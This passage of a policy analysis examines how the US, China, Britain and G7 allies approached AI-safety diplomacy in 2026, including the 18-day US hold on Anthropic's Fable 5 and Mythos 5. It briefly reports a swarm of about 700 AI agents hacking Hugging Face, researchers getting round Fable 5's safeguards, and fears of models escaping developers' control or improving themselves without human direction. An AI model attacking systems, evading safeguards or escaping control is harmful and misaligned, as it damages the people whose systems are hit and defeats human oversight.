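While it rejected global rules, the Trump administration was talking to China about AI. Trump and Xi discussed an official dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but did not formalise it (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the dialogue was now in place and that the two sides might meet again in about two months. He had also proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how this would work.

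The two presidents met in Washington four days later. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Trump posted beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

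Washington made the notification proposal six days after the "hoax" remark and two days before the "globalist scheme" speech, so it offered to cooperate while its public statements were at their most dismissive. The cost version is consistent with this, since a warning system would not delay a product or limit a training run. The belief explanation fits less well, because a government that thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to want warnings, unless the incidents it has in mind are cyberattacks, which it does take seriously.

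New evidence of danger might also explain part of the offer. In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The hack could explain some of the urgency and perhaps the notification system, but not the decision to start talking, because Trump and Xi had discussed a dialogue two months earlier. If the list of incidents that the two sides agree to report includes models escaping their developers' control, American officials are probably worried about more than hackers.

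Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that a notification system requires only that the two countries recognise shared vulnerabilities, not that they trust each other first. Earlier direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, expects the system to do little to slow competition between the two countries' companies.

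### Britain: host, refuser and host again

Britain has changed direction twice while its place in the compute supply chain stayed almost the same. Throughout, it had some chips suited to training, one American-owned frontier lab and no leading cloud company. It hosted the first summit in November 2023 and focused it on frontier risk, then declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, which he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree to during Britain's presidency in 2027.

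*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should be used for purposes such as science and medicine and kept out of the hands of "bad actors". Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which he called a "dangerous tipping point".

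So far the guardrails include no threshold, compute limit or penalty. On the day of the announcement, an opposition MP, David Reed, asked whether the foreign secretary had discussed with American officials a proposal to let the US government temporarily halt advanced AI development. In a reply on 3 December, recorded in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister described regular contact with Washington and repeated Burnham's plans, but did not mention a power to halt development. Britain is asking other governments for more than it did in 2025, but it has not yet publicly backed the kind of limit that would test its belief.

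A change of party can explain only one of Britain's two changes of position. A Conservative government hosted the 2023 summit and a Labour government refused in Paris, but Labour was still in power when Burnham proposed the Compact, although the prime minister had changed since June 2026, when Keir Starmer still led the government. Following the United States could explain the refusal in Paris but not the Compact, because Trump had said eleven days before Burnham's announcement that the United States opposed robust regulation.

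Burnham himself pointed to new evidence. On 28 November he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and had been briefed by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The institute found that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can yet reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A week earlier, attackers who Burnham believed were using AI tools had struck the Department for Work and Pensions.

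But the plan is older than that evidence. On 22 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham wanted to broker a global agreement through the G20, with Britain as an "honest broker". The November briefing may have made the plan more urgent to him and turned his attention to self-improving AI, but it can't have given him the idea. The phrase "honest broker" fits a government that wants the prestige of a successful presidency at least as well as one that has just become alarmed.

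Britain's need for access to American models may be a material motive for its stance. The AI Security Institute can test a model before release only if the developer provides it. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released a model called Mythos 5.1 in September without giving the institute a chance to test it first, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The British government said in December that the institute continued to test the most capable models before their release, so it had not lost access altogether. Still, an international promise that independent experts may check developers would give Britain more secure access than a company's goodwill does.

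Britain's response to an American offer could distinguish this motive from fear of the technology. If Washington guaranteed the institute early access to every American model but rejected the other guardrails, a government that mainly wanted access would accept, while one that feared losing control of AI would keep pressing for the rest. Britain's conduct after its presidency ends would show how much it had been motivated by wanting a successful event.

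The budget is some evidence that the government is sincere. It put another £500 million into frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. But the government has not said how much of this will pay for testing frontier models, and a country worried only about hackers would want much of the same spending.

### China before and after the chip controls

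In October 2022, US export controls restricted China's access to advanced chips. If that access shapes a country's diplomacy, China's AI safety proposals from before the controls should differ from those that came after.

China's preference for negotiating at the UN does not seem to come from the US export controls on AI chips. China joined the consensus on UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, eleven months before the controls. Washington had already restricted the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei by then, so this does not show how China acted before any US restrictions. But even without a shortage of AI chips, China had a reason to favour a forum in which the United States has one vote among 193.

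China's demands there changed more clearly. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which Xi launched on 18 October 2023, opposes technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt the AI supply chain. Washington had tightened the chip controls the day before, but Chinese officials must have written most of the text earlier, in response to the first year of controls rather than the new ones. The 2024 resolution on AI capacity, Ma Zhaoxu's attack on "technological barriers" in 2025 and the founding of WAICO in 2026 all developed the theme of access.

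China's stated beliefs can't explain that addition, because they changed so little. Chinese officials warned about loss of control in 2023 and were still doing so in 2026. On the visit to Washington when Xi spoke of human control, he also made looser chip controls one of his main requests, according to Roytburg. Lim and Kok similarly write that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that would stop it catching up with the United States.

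However, the effect of the controls is easy to overstate. In the UN speeches that Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło coded, Chinese diplomats spent far more time offering poorer countries a share in AI than complaining about American restrictions.

That emphasis points to the main rival explanation, that China uses AI to compete with Washington for the support of developing countries. An appeal for open access would serve that purpose even if Chinese labs had all the chips they wanted. The appeal has drawn support from Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, which warned at the Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

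The periods when Washington loosened the controls could help distinguish the explanations. If a chip shortage drives Beijing's complaints, Chinese speeches should mention barriers less often in the months after each loosening. If Beijing complains to attract partners, the frequency of its complaints should instead follow the schedule of UN meetings. Coding speeches by month would be enough for a first test.

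A US offer of better chips in return for outside evaluation of frontier models would be more revealing. China stayed out of a statement encouraging such evaluation at Seoul in May 2024, six months after it had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Its holdings and stated beliefs had changed little, but the Seoul text was more demanding. If China accepted the offer, its chip shortage would have been the obstacle. A refusal would suggest that Beijing cared more about keeping outsiders away from its labs than about getting better chips.

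### The Fable 5 hold

In June 2026 Washington changed its allies' access to advanced AI overnight, while their beliefs about the danger had little time to change. The allies kept their chips and data centres, so their scores for holdings stayed the same, but they lost the use of models run by another country's companies. The episode is therefore a test of the dependence and access versions.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from both, whether they lived abroad or in the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

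On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still in talks with the government about when foreign partners could have Mythos 5.

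The government never published the order. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* (2026), the order's most likely legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used this power for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, but never so broadly.

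Partners responded quickly, and mostly by asking for access.

| Partner | Response in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Asked for an exemption, which Washington refused |
| France | Asked for access and for joint regulation by democracies; promised more money for French AI |
| Canada | Called for more suppliers and less reliance on a few models |
| India | Asked for "broad and inclusive" access |
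| European Commission | Said that controls should not discriminate against trusted partners |

The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* repeats a Telegraph report that a source close to Trump gave the British request "zero chance". DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) also reports the refusal, as well as the request Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi made at the G7 summit in Évian. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) quotes Mark Carney's advice to "build out and diversify". Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) reports that the European Commission's spokesman challenged anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe.

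At the summit's opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several members raised a "trusted partners" scheme with the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It would have let selected countries or companies use the most advanced American models. They reached no agreement that evening, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that President Macron took up the idea with the other leaders and the heads of the AI companies two days later.

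The access version predicts these requests, which came from countries that are not short of compute. Britain, France, Canada and India all have chips suited to training. A country can evidently score 2 for compute on its territory and still have to ask for help when someone else owns the best model. The usual measure of access counts chips within a country's borders, so it would not have shown this dependence.

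The allies did not dispute that the models could be dangerous. Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger but criticised the response as "strictly nationalist", according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and argued that European access was in both sides' interest, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Losing access changed what the allies asked for, but their belief in the danger stayed roughly constant, and there was no visible change in how strict they thought safety rules should be.

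The hold also did not stop them from cooperating with Washington in the short term. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". Yet 35 governments signed the American statement on AI opportunity on 25 June, while the controls were still in force. Bertuzzi notes that Brussels had been preparing to join Pax Silica when the hold began, and it joined that month anyway. The dependence version predicts this, although the nearly complete approval process could also explain it. A State Department representative told The National that dominance in technology and protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive".

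The hold may itself have been new evidence of danger, and Washington's closest allies might reasonably have become more worried if it considered a model too risky for them. How worried they should have been depends on why Washington acted, and the accounts differ. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and a senior White House official called the controls "a last resort", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports another motive, fear that China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic, which had an interest in the matter, found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws. Just Security records speculation that the government was targeting the company, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

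The partners' requests help show whether they were alarmed by the model or concerned about losing access to it. An alarmed government would ask for tests, incident reports or limits before it asked to have the model back. Most of the requests in June were about supply, and only Macron clearly combined access with regulation, so the partners seem to have learned more about Washington than about the model.

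The hold may not explain why several allies signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026 without the United States. Farrell and Newman's example of ZTE suggests that a country cut off by its supplier will look for alternatives, but the controls applied to foreigners everywhere, including South Koreans and Indians, and neither South Korea nor India signed. Beliefs could also have changed in the five months between the hold and the declaration, especially since the Hugging Face attack happened in that time.

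An analyst could still look for a lasting effect by comparing countries that relied heavily on the suspended models with countries that hardly used them:

effect = change among heavy users − change among light users.

Suppose, with invented figures, that support for an international guarantee of access to AI models rose from 40% to 70% among governments of heavily reliant countries and from 40% to 50% among the others. The hold would then account for about 20 points of the 30-point rise in the reliant group, if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. The calculation requires figures on how much each country's hospitals, banks and ministries used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before 12 June. Fable 5 had been available for only three days by then, so researchers would probably have to use figures for Anthropic's earlier models instead.
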